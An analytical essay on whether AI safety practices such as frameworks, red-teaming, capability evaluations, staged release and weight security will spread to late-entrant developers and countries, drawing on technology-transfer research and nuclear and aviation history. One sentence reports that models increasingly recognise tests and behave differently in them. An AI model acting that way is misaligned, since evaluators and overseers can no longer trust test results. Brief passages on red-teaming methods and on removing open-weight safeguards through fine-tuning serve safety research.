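# Will safety practices spread to late-entrant AI developers and countries?

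## What would it mean for a safety practice to spread?

AI safety practices spread when developers that reach advanced AI later adopt the precautions that earlier ones worked out. Those precautions date mostly from 2019 to 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did much of the work. These companies test whether a new model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, ask people to attack its safeguards, publish rules about what they will do if the tests go badly, release the model in steps, and guard the files that contain it. Almost all of this began voluntarily. Other companies and some states have since come close to the same level of capability, and it is uncertain whether they will adopt the precautions as quickly.

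### Five practices and where they began

The oldest of the five is staged release, in which a developer releases a model in steps, to a few users first or in a weaker version, and looks for trouble before taking the next step. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs and that the company feared people would use for fake news and spam. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called its weights), in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Over those nine months OpenAI watched online forums for plans to misuse GPT-2 and found some discussion of misuse but hardly any attempts to carry it out.

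Red-teaming is much older than AI. Red pieces stood for the enemy in the Prussian army's war games of the early nineteenth century. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea from those games through the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations to the US National Security Agency, whose red teams attacked classified computer systems in the 1980s. Testers attack AI models mostly by typing. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) dates the company's use of outside testers to the 2022 launch of DALL-E 2, an image generator. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a large exercise at Anthropic, which recruited 324 crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly in open conversation. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and Anthropic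 used those choices to train a second model that scores replies for harm. The company published all 38,961 attacks, along with its instructions and rates of pay, in the hope that the field would settle on common methods. About fifty workers produced roughly four fifths of the attacks, so the collection largely reflects what a small group thought to try.

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a particular harm, such as a novice trying to make a known pathogen. Testers write tasks that such a person would need done, give them to the model, and compare its performance with a level they have chosen as worrying. Much of the work is elicitation, which means finding the prompts, extra training and software tools that bring out the model's best performance. ARC Evals, a Berkeley team that later became the nonprofit METR, ran an early test of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude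 before their wide release in 2023. The test checked whether the models could copy themselves, earn money and acquire computing power without help. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) set out the general method, distinguished what a model is able to do from what it is inclined to do, and proposed tests for both.

A safety framework sets out in advance how a company will respond to test results. Usually, the company commits to taking specific precautions before going on if a model has a given capability. Anthropic's framework, for instance, requires stronger security and stricter controls on use for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the concept to METR's own work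 in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework on 18 September that year, and OpenAI followed three months later with a trial version.

Weight security has no clear starting date, since companies guarded trade secrets long before they had AI models. Weights need special care because they are the whole product of training. RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, whereas someone who stole the weights of such a model could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records an early failure in 2022, when Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages but the weights leaked after twelve days. Seven American companies made the first joint pledge to protect their unreleased weights in July 2023, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and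 Trustworthy AI* (2023). According to JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, only staff whose jobs required it would have access, and each company would run a programme to detect insider threats.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments, hosting a summit in Seoul, got a wider group of sixteen developers to promise most of these things at once. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and the list of signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI of China. According to METR's *Common Elements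 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a detailed safety policy when they signed, so the other thirteen were in effect promising to adopt what those three already had.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. It would assess the risks of its most advanced models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and give specific examples. If no safeguard could keep a model below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy it. Signatories also promised to have their own staff and outsiders red-team their models, to provide enough people and money to carry out the policy, and to report publicly on how they did so.

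The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty. They do not include staged release, and their security clause covers only unreleased weights, so a company that publishes its weights can sign without contradiction. Zhipu was at first the only Chinese signatory, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the absence of most others conspicuous. Nvidia and Magic from the United States and MiniMax and 01.ai from China joined just before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba were in neither group, although Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) single them out for open models that perform comparably to the leading closed ones.

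### Who counts as a late entrant

A developer is a late entrant if it gets close to the most capable existing models after others have already established the safety practice. This doesn't depend on the firm's age. Anthropic, founded in 2021, wrote the first safety framework, while Samsung Electronics, founded in 1969, would be a late entrant if its models came near the frontier tomorrow. A developer can also adopt a practice slowly without being a late entrant. Google DeepMind published its framework about eight months after Anthropic, but it had been at the frontier all along.

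Late entrants differ widely in what they start with. A new company such as xAI or Mistral, both founded in 2023, has no established routines, though it can hire people who learned them elsewhere. An established company that turns to frontier AI, as Naver and Nvidia have, already has lawyers, security staff and product-testing routines, but they weren't set up for a model that might help someone make a weapon. A national programme, such as the Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute, answers to officials more than to customers and may have good reasons to test in secret.

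### From hearing of a practice to keeping it up

For a company, "adopting" red-teaming can mean anything from mentioning it in a press release to doing months of skilled work. It helps to split adoption into five steps, each harder for outsiders to see than the one before.

| Step | What the developer does | What outsiders can look at |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Knowing | Its staff understand what the practice is and why others follow it | Research papers, hiring, attendance at summits |
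| 2. Announcing | It promises in public to follow the practice | Signatures, published frameworks |
| 3. Doing | It applies the practice to its actual models | Test reports published with a model, statements by outside testers |
| 4. Doing it competently | It gets results that a skilled independent team would also get | Repeat tests by others, full descriptions of the elicitation |
| 5. Keeping it up under pressure | It carries on when a test delays a launch or costs money | The record over several releases, postponed launches, changes to the framework |

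Announcements get most of the attention because they are easy to count. A forum post from the time of the summit, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, complained that almost nobody read the leaders' existing policies or checked whether they followed them. The gap between the second step and the third can be large, even among leaders. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

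Competence is harder to judge from outside, partly because testers find nothing both when a model is safe and when the test is bad. Bengio and colleagues point out that the outcome of red-teaming depends on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. Models have also become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it. Even a careful test can go out of date. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it significantly better. An honest evaluation in its first months would therefore have understated what it could do. A framework can at least commit the company to look for such hidden ability. METR found this commitment in seven of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

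On the last step, Bengio and colleagues found only limited assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks, because most frameworks are recent and no standard outside audit exists.

A company that publishes no test results may have good reasons to keep them private, so we can conclude less from its silence than it might seem. Shevlane and colleagues list several such reasons. Results can show an attacker what is possible. Another developer could train a model on the test questions to make it more dangerous, and criminals could use a tester's clever elicitation methods. If the questions get into the training data of later models, high scores become meaningless. A rival that sees early scores may also rush its own release. Under the Seoul text, signatories may withhold information that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity is disproportionate to the public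 benefit of sharing it, though they should still share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments.

So silence is weak evidence that a company skipped a test, but much better evidence about the second step, because a framework works only if people can read it. A company that tests seriously can usually show something, even if only a summary or a statement from an outside evaluator, so silence over five releases is stronger evidence than silence over one.

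### Two lags

A late entrant lags behind the leader in both capability and safety practice. The capability lag is the time between when a leader reaches some ability, such as giving useful help with bioweapons, and when the follower reaches it. The practice lag is the time between when a leader has a working precaution against that ability and when the follower has one that works as well, which means reaching at least the fourth step. The danger arises whenever the follower has the ability without the precaution.

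The length of that period depends on one more thing, which is how early the leader prepared. Call the capability lag C, the practice lag P, and the leader's head start H, the time by which its precaution was ready before the ability appeared. Counting from the day the leader reaches the ability, the follower reaches it at time C and has its own precaution at time P − H. The unguarded period is therefore

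P − H − C

and a result of zero or less means that the precaution arrived in time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the follower needs nine months to match the ability and eighteen to match the precaution, and that the leader was ready six months early. The follower then goes three months unguarded. If the leader was itself six months late, the period grows to fifteen. A practice can thus spread fairly slowly without harm, provided that leaders build it early and followers are far behind. Neither condition is safe to assume. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, put the lag between the best freely downloadable models and the best closed ones at under a year, and shrinking. P is harder to put a date on, since only the first two steps reliably leave public documents behind.

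GPT-2 was an early example of both lags. Before OpenAI finished its nine-month staged release, a student at the Technical University of Munich and a group of students at Brown University had independently replicated the model. OpenAI's caution also spread, but unevenly. The Munich student dropped a plan to publish after talking with researchers, while the Brown group went ahead, partly to show that the model could be replicated. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own text generator, GROVER, in stages. OpenAI concluded that withholding GPT-2 no longer offered much protection, because a motivated group could rebuild it.

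### Why one careless developer matters

The public could be poorly protected even if most developers had good safety practices. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Those safeguards protect the public only as long as someone whom one company refuses cannot get the same help from another. For this kind of misuse, protection therefore depends more on the least careful developer with a capable enough model than on the average developer.

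The damage from a safety lapse depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. With a closed model, users send requests to the company's computers, and the company can filter them, shut accounts or withdraw the model altogether. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them privately. A site that hosts the files can delete them, which stops casual users, but copies remain elsewhere. The downloaded model includes any safeguards trained into it, but these are fairly easy to remove. Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples has undone attempts to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. For a developer of open models, the test before release is therefore close to the last chance to prevent harm, and a later update cannot fix what that test misses. Theft of the weights can leave a closed developer in the same position,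 so weight security belongs on the list.

Open weights also let researchers examine a model, let people with private data keep it on their own machines, and let poorer countries build on work they could not afford to repeat. Many users have neither the skill nor the desire to remove safeguards, and a follower whose model is far from having any dangerous ability adds little risk, even if the follower is careless. Some developers also argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. That is reasonable for a single release, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. A follower that publishes a dangerous model without testing it also gives the next follower an argument for doing the same.

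## What does research on technology transfer predict?

Most research on how know-how moves between organisations concerns factories, machines and office routines, and the knowledge it studies is profitable to adopt. Safety practices often aren't, so the findings may not fully apply to them. The findings still help explain why one company can copy a practice in weeks while another, with the same documents, never gets it to work.

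### Absorptive capacity

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that companies do research partly to make discoveries and partly to be able to use other people's. They rejected economists' long-held assumption that published knowledge is more or less free to use. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, trace that assumption to work by Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow around 1960. If it were true, a late entrant could match the leaders' safety testing by reading their papers.

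In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They think this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. They cite an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed.

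Their 1989 model comes down to one equation:

z = M + g(M) × (t × S + T)

Here z is the knowledge a firm ends up with, M is its own research, S is the research of other firms, t is the share of S that leaks out, and T is public knowledge from places such as universities. The firm can absorb a fraction g of this outside knowledge, where g lies between 0 and 1 and rises with M. An extra unit of the firm's own research adds one unit of knowledge directly and also raises the fraction of outside knowledge it can absorb, so the marginal return is 1 + g′(M) × (t × S + T).

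As an invented example, suppose other labs have done 100 units of safety research, half of which outsiders can learn about, and universities add 20 units. That makes 70 units available. A lab that has done 2 units of its own research (M = 2) and can absorb a tenth of what is available ends with 2 + 7 = 9 units of knowledge. A lab with M = 10 that can absorb half ends with 10 + 35 = 45. The second lab did eight more units of research but ends with 36 more units of knowledge. The table shows how the two labs' totals change if the leaders publish more, or if the knowledge is easy to use.

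| Situation | Units on offer | Small lab (M = 2) | Larger lab (M = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 70 | 9 | 45 |
| Leaders publish more (t = 0.8) | 100 | 12 | 60 |
| Knowledge is so easy that both labs absorb nine tenths | 70 | 65 | 73 |

When the leaders publish more, the small lab gains three units and the larger one fifteen, so openness alone can widen the gap between followers. When the knowledge is easy to absorb, the small lab nearly catches up. Cohen and Levinthal say that if a firm can use outside knowledge without special expertise, its own research has no effect on how much it absorbs. A set of multiple-choice questions with a script that marks the answers takes almost no special expertise to use. A firm's own research matters more when knowledge is complex, builds on earlier findings, changes quickly or exists mainly in people's heads.

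*Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush* (Grünfeld 2001) models g as aM/(1 + aM), where M is a firm's own research and a measures how much that research helps it learn. With a = 0.1, a lab absorbs half of the available knowledge at M = 10 but needs M = 40 to absorb four fifths. On a curve like this, a lab gains most from its first few units of research, which is somewhat encouraging for late entrants that start with almost none.

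Leahy and Neary criticize the 1989 model for assuming that the fraction of outside research a firm absorbs depends only on the firm's own research. Under that assumption, a team of three would absorb the same fraction of a thousand papers as of ten. They also point out that a firm's own research helps it absorb more only when absorption is neither effortless nor impossible.

The evidence for the model is indirect because it measures what firms spent on research, not what they learned. Cohen and Levinthal combined a survey of research managers with spending records from the mid-1970s, covering 1,719 business units of 318 American firms. Research spending increased more with the relevance of outside science when that science was basic, and so took work to apply, than when it was applied science that already suited industry's needs. Firms that do research in order to learn would spend this way.

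*R&D/Returns Causality* reports, to the contrary, that spending more on research had no effect on a firm's ability to benefit from its rivals' work once the analysis accounted for some firms being better at research than others. If that is right, the size of a lab's safety team would be a poor guide to how much it can absorb from other labs, because a well-run lab with a small team could absorb more than a badly run lab with a large one.

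### What a small safety team can take in

A lab with two or three safety researchers can at least follow the literature. Management researchers call people who monitor outside work and explain it to their colleagues gatekeepers. According to Cohen and Levinthal, relying on gatekeepers works badly when their colleagues lack the background to understand the explanation, or when the field changes so fast that nobody knows which part of the company should use a new finding. For example, a gatekeeper may read that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Someone still has to redesign the company's tests, and a manager has to understand why that should delay a launch.

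Cohen and Levinthal expect hiring experienced people to help a firm less than one might hope, because much useful expertise is specific to the firm, such as knowledge of its tools, its habits and who decides what. They cite a study by Lee and Allen, which found that new technical staff took considerable time to fit in.

A firm that neglects a field early on can also lose the ability to recognize evidence that the field matters, and catching up gets more expensive the longer it waits. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout. An AI company that employs nobody able to run a serious biology test will have trouble telling whether its model has become dangerous, so it may see no reason to hire someone who could find out, even if nobody there is reckless.

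Late entrants near the frontier, though, already employ people who know how to train and prompt models, and this related knowledge helps with red-teaming and elicitation. *The network advantage* (2026), which applies absorptive capacity to AI patenting, predicts that firms with more of it will be better at turning outside AI research into products. Biology and counter-espionage are further from an AI engineer's daily work, so the same company may pick up some safety practices easily and struggle with those that require expertise in these fields.

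### From knowing a practice to using it

In a 2002 review, Shaker Zahra and Gerard George divided absorptive capacity into potential capacity, which is the ability to acquire and assimilate outside knowledge, and realised capacity, which is the ability to combine that knowledge with what the firm already does and use it. *Absorptive capacities and economic growth in low and middle income economies* (2021) applies these four abilities to whole countries. Potential capacity is enough for a developer to understand a safety practice, but running a competent test also takes realised capacity. A company can have high potential capacity and little realised capacity, for instance if its researchers attend safety workshops but have no say over releases.

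In *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, Szulanski (1996) studied what goes wrong when one part of a company tries to copy another part's successful practice. The study covered 122 transfers of 38 practices at eight companies, including Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. The practices ranged from software development procedures to schemes in which staff appraise their managers, and all of them needed the coordinated work of many people. Szulanski surveyed the unit that had the practice, the unit that wanted it and a third party, then used the 271 completed questionnaires to calculate which combination of barriers correlated most closely with the difficulties people reported.

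In Szulanski's results, the recipient's lack of absorptive capacity had the largest weight in explaining such trouble, at 0.53. Causal ambiguity, which means that nobody can say exactly why the practice works, came next at 0.34, followed by a distant or laborious relationship between the two units at 0.33. Managers tend to blame jealousy, poor incentives or dislike of other people's ideas, but lack of motivation had less weight, at 0.18 for the recipient and 0.05 for the source.

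Causal ambiguity, or uncertainty about why a practice works, could make a good red team hard to copy. The team's success may depend on its members, its software or the weeks it had to work, so a company that copies only the software may miss what made the team effective.

Motivation probably matters more for AI safety than these figures suggest. Szulanski chose companies that had strong incentives to spread good practices and were already trying to do so, which left few unwilling recipients in the sample. Abandoned transfers are also largely missing. Because some answers were missing, the main analysis used only 87 questionnaires, but the same three barriers ranked highest in a second analysis of 142. Each transfer took place within a single company, whereas transfers between rival AI labs also face trade secrecy and legal obstacles.

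Contrary to expectation, units that were good at making practices routine had somewhat more trouble with a new one. Szulanski suggests this may be because they first had to unlearn the old one. If so, a young lab may find it easier to start serious safety testing than an established company that already has its own way of testing products.

### Knowledge that people can't write down

Experts can rarely write down everything they know. What they leave out, called tacit knowledge, passes between people who work together or at least talk at length. The sociologist Harry Collins gave the classic example in *The TEA Set* (1974), which describes several British laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The design had been published, but no laboratory got a laser working from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been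 in touch with someone who had a working laser, and advice from go-betweens who had never built one wasn't enough. Even people with working lasers did not always know which details made them work. For example, a copy could fail because certain wires were too long, and circuit diagrams don't show wire length.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, found the same thing on a larger scale. American weapon designers told the researchers that it took years of apprenticeship before they trusted a newcomer's judgement. The designers had computer simulations, but they needed judgement to decide when to believe them. MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared national programmes. The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but it still took about four years from the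 start of its crash programme to its first test, longer than the Americans had needed. Much of that time went on finding uranium and building reactors, so tacit knowledge explains only part of the delay.

In "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that countries could partly lose the ability to design nuclear weapons if a generation of designers retired without training successors, because the surviving documents would not be enough. An AI developer could lose a safety practice in a similar way, and much faster, if a handful of experienced testers left together.

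Tacit knowledge can eventually be built into tools. People can use a laser today without visiting its inventors because manufacturers have built the know-how into the product. Test software could capture some of the skill in AI evaluation in the same way, though eliciting a model's full capabilities still seems to depend a lot on experience.

### Copying the form

Companies sometimes adopt a practice without much interest in whether it works. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field more alike, even if the practices they copy don't make them better at their work. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from other organisations that a company depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads managers who don't know what to do to copy someone who looks successful. Professional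 pressure comes from staff who trained in the same places and carry the same ideas of proper practice from job to job.

All three are easy to imagine in AI. A government hosting a summit might ask for a safety framework, a new lab with no idea what one should contain might copy Anthropic's, and researchers who move between companies might expect their new employer to have one. Since nobody knows for certain which safety methods work, imitation is a sensible choice even for a lab that means well. Outsiders can therefore infer little about why two companies wrote safety frameworks from the fact that the frameworks are similar.

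John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt formal structures because the people around them expect it, and gain legitimacy by doing so. If a structure gets in the way of daily work, they keep it separate from that work and discourage close inspection. This symbolic adoption should be most common where outsiders can easily see that a structure exists but can hardly see whether it affects the work. Safety frameworks fit that description well. Szulanski likewise lists feigned acceptance among the responses of unwilling recipients.

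A safety framework that a company publishes for show can gain substance later. Someone has to write it, and that person may take the job seriously. The company's staff, journalists and regulators can then quote the framework to the company when it releases a model. So a thin first framework has some value, though it falls short of full adoption.

### Countries that start late

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) studied fifteen technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries. It found that countries adopted them 45 years after their invention on average, with shorter delays for newer technologies. Comin and Martí Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) separated when a technology arrives from how intensively people then use it. For example, a country can get its first telephone line early and still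 have few telephones per person decades later. The study found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones on arrival dates but falling further behind on intensity of use.

Something similar could happen with AI safety. Most countries with an advanced developer might soon have an AI safety institute and one or two published safety frameworks, while the gap between countries in the share of models tested thoroughly keeps growing. The comparison is loose, because telephones and tractors benefit the people who buy them, while a safety test may mainly protect people other than the developer who runs it.

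By contrast, Alexander Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that latecomers have the easier job. He observed that countries which industrialised after Britain could start with the newest machinery and skip stages that Britain had gone through. They also found substitutes for things Britain had that they lacked. For example, large banks supplied capital to German industry, and in Russia the state supplied much of it.

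Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, show how his argument fits with absorptive capacity. In the simple model they present, a country advances through its own inventions and through imitation, and imitation adds

m × (frontier level − own level)

where m is the intensity of imitation. Say the frontier stands at 100 and m is 0.2. A country at 50 gains 10 from imitation in a year, while a country at 80 gains only 4, so the one further behind moves faster. But m itself may fall with distance, because a country needs more skilled people the further it has to go. If m is only 0.05 for a country at 20, that country also gains 4, and drops further behind whenever the frontier advances faster than it does. Skilled people make this worse by moving to where others like them already work. Aghion and Jaravel cite a study of American states in which such migration accounted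 for nearly 40% of the effect of research education on growth.

Late entrants in AI are mostly in a good position by this measure because they are close to the frontier in capability and have strong engineers. They can start with a current framework instead of an early draft, avoid methods that failed elsewhere, and buy some testing from outside firms. But if the leaders gained tacit knowledge from an early failure, a latecomer that avoids the failure may not gain that knowledge.

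### Safety pays its adopter less

Gerschenkron's latecomers wanted better machinery because it made them richer, but a safety practice often benefits everyone else more than the company that adopts it. In the worked example, moving from M = 2 to M = 10 took eight units of research and produced 36 units of knowledge. If the lab benefits from all 36, the research is well worth doing. If only a fifth of the benefit goes to the lab and the rest to the public, the lab gets 7.2 units for its eight, and a purely commercial manager would reject the project. The lab might therefore absorb the leaders' capability research very well and their safety research badly, even with the same staff and the same access to papers.

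The spread of clean technology is a close parallel. Lower carbon emissions benefit the whole world, so each country is tempted to leave the cost to others. Aghion and Jaravel describe an argument by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that rich countries can overcome this problem by developing clean technology and making it easy to copy, until poorer countries choose it without a carbon tax of their own. Trade can undermine this approach, because if one region restricts dirty production, factories may move elsewhere and sell their goods back. Users could likewise move to a less careful AI developer if the leaders' precautions delayed their models or made them more annoying to use. Aghion and Jaravel leave open whether clean research in rich countries is enough to make poorer ones invest in the skills they need to copy it, and the same doubt applies to safety research.

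Safety knowledge should spread more easily than commercially valuable research in one respect, because labs have less reason to withhold it. In Grünfeld's model, two rivals that learn a lot from each other's research may both cut back on it, since each one's discoveries help the other. But a better test of whether an AI system can help someone make bioweapons wins few customers, so a lab loses little by sharing it. The lab may even gain if the test helps a rival avoid a serious accident, which could bring public anger and strict rules on every company.

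### What to expect of each practice

None of this research gives a rate of spread that could be applied to AI. It does suggest which parts of each practice should spread early and which late, and what evidence would disprove that prediction.

| Practice | Should spread early | Should spread late, or only in form | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A published document much like the leaders' | Precise thresholds, and launches that the company delays because of them | Late entrants often hold back a model under their own framework |
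| Red-teaming | Attacks with public prompts and tools | Long exercises by skilled and varied teams | Independent teams find no more flaws in late entrants' models than in the leaders' |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Public question sets with automatic marking | Strong elicitation, and tests that need biologists or security experts | Outside testers get the same results as the late entrants did |
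| Staged release | Limited previews of closed models | Any delay that costs a company its place in the race, above all for open-weight models | Developers of open models regularly wait for test results before they publish |
| Weight security | Standard protections at companies that sell access to closed models | Defence against skilled spies, and any protection for weights that the company means to publish | Companies leave valuable secret weights poorly guarded |

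Weight security differs from the other practices because a company that sells access to a closed model loses its own investment if a thief takes the weights. It can also hire security engineers from banks and software firms, whose skills don't depend on AI lab experience. Dangerous-capability evaluation looks like the hardest practice to spread, because the skill is scarce and most of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer.

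The theories also make different predictions that evidence could test. If Gerschenkron's theory fits better, late entrants should learn to test competently in less time than the leaders took, even with small teams. If Cohen and Levinthal's theory fits better, developers that do little safety research of their own should keep missing dangers that outside testers find, and more published methods should help them only a little. If poor incentives are the main obstacle, the same developers should improve quickly once a law or a large customer requires it, even if the leaders share nothing more.

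## Did safety practices reach latecomers in other dangerous industries?

Nuclear weapons, airliners, reactors and chemical plants can all harm people far from their owners, and many countries and companies adopted them after others had learned how to make them safer. Their history gives only a rough check on the predictions from technology transfer, because researchers have studied few of the episodes closely.

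### Coded locks for a rival's bombs

A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, when it kept many weapons on allied bases in Europe, some under very light guard. The first locks were simple and took a short code. Later ones took longer codes, shut down after a few wrong guesses, and were built so deep into the weapon that a thief would almost have to rebuild it to bypass them.

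American officials had good reason to want their enemies to have such locks too, since a rogue Soviet officer could start a war as easily as a rogue American one. But the United States shared safeguards with some rivals and refused to share them with others. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tries to explain the difference by comparing four episodes, using archives and 20 interviews.

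In Ding's explanation, how a safeguard spreads depends on how complex it is. Competent weapons engineers can design a simple coded lock themselves once they know that someone has put one on a bomb. A complex safeguard has to fit a particular warhead, and much of the know-how for fitting it is tacit, so engineers from the two countries have to talk at length. Those talks are risky because the giver may reveal how to defeat its own locks and the receiver may reveal how its warheads work. Ding argues that complex safeguards therefore pass only between countries whose engineers already meet regularly and have learned to trust each other.

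| Period | Rival | Safeguard | Contact between weapons scientists | Did the United States share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1963 | Soviet Union | Simple | Little | Yes, through speeches and conferences |
| 1990–1999 | China | Complex | New and fragile | No |
| 1998–2003 | Pakistan | Complex | Hardly any | No |
| 1994–2007 | Russia | Complex | Extensive | Yes |

John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan in December 1962, so telling the Soviets about them did not require anyone to visit a weapons laboratory.

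Russia later got much more. American and Soviet scientists had measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, and the heads of their weapons laboratories exchanged visits in 1992. By the time the two governments signed an agreement on warhead safety and security in December 1994, many of the people who would carry it out already knew each other.

China, a latecomer in nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety, was also eager to learn, and the Americans were just as eager to work with it, according to Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Cooperation on weapons was harder, and a formal programme between the two countries' weapons laboratories began only in the mid-1990s. It collapsed in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs.

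Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The New York Times reported in 2007 that after the September 2001 attacks, the United States had given Pakistan equipment to guard its arsenal, such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, but had withheld its nuclear weapon locks. Each country distrusted the other, and some Pakistanis feared that American locks would contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons.

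Friendlier politics could also explain why Russia got more help than China. But the United States told the Soviet Union about its locks in the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis, and refused to share them with Pakistan even while the two were allies against al-Qaeda. Law better explains the refusal to Pakistan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers from helping any other country make nuclear weapons, and a cautious lawyer might think this covers locks. The treaty can't explain the refusal to China, which it recognises as a nuclear power.

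Officials may also worry that safer weapons encourage riskier behaviour. A country that keeps its warheads in pieces, for fear of theft or accident, might assemble them and put them on alert once it had good locks. This worry was plausible for Pakistan and perhaps for China, but much less so for Russia, which already had many weapons on alert. The outcomes of the four cases fit this explanation about as well as Ding's, so his argument depends heavily on what officials said and wrote about their reasons.

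There are also only four cases, and the United States is the giver in all of them. Only one combines a complex safeguard with close contact, and it came just after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Washington feared that someone would steal Soviet weapons and Congress was paying for much of the work to secure them. The comparison also explains what the leader was willing to share better than what the latecomer did next. Soviet leaders had their own reasons for wanting a lock on their generals' weapons, so McNaughton's speech may have made little difference to them.

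Experts can at least stay in contact when relations between their governments worsen. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes joint work between Stanford University and Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on subjects such as nuclear terrorism. This work grew out of older relationships between American and Chinese scientists. In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, but experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Interviewed in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), Ding recommends building such channels for AI early, so that they already exist if very powerful systems arrive and both governments want to cooperate.

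### Airlines and the states that license them

Aviation safety depends less on trust between rivals, because a country can refuse to let a foreign airline land. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards, and each of its 193 member states licenses and inspects its own airlines. ICAO can't fine an airline or ground it. Since 1999 it has instead audited the states. Its auditors check whether a state has the laws, regulations, inspectors, technical expertise and oversight systems that safe flying requires, as Asian Aviation explains. They work through a long list of questions, and the state's score is

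100 × (satisfactory answers ÷ questions that apply)

so a state that satisfied them on 420 questions out of 600 would score 70%. If they find an immediate danger that the state fails to correct, ICAO warns its other members.

The penalties come from individual governments. The United States began assessing foreign regulators in 1992, after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York in 1990. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether a country's regulator meets ICAO's standards. If it doesn't, that country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add any, and American airlines may not sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. These limits apply to well-run airlines too, which gives them a reason to lobby their own government for better inspectors. The European Union is harsher. Since 2006 it has published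 a list of airlines that may not fly there, which often includes all or nearly all of the airlines licensed by a weak regulator.

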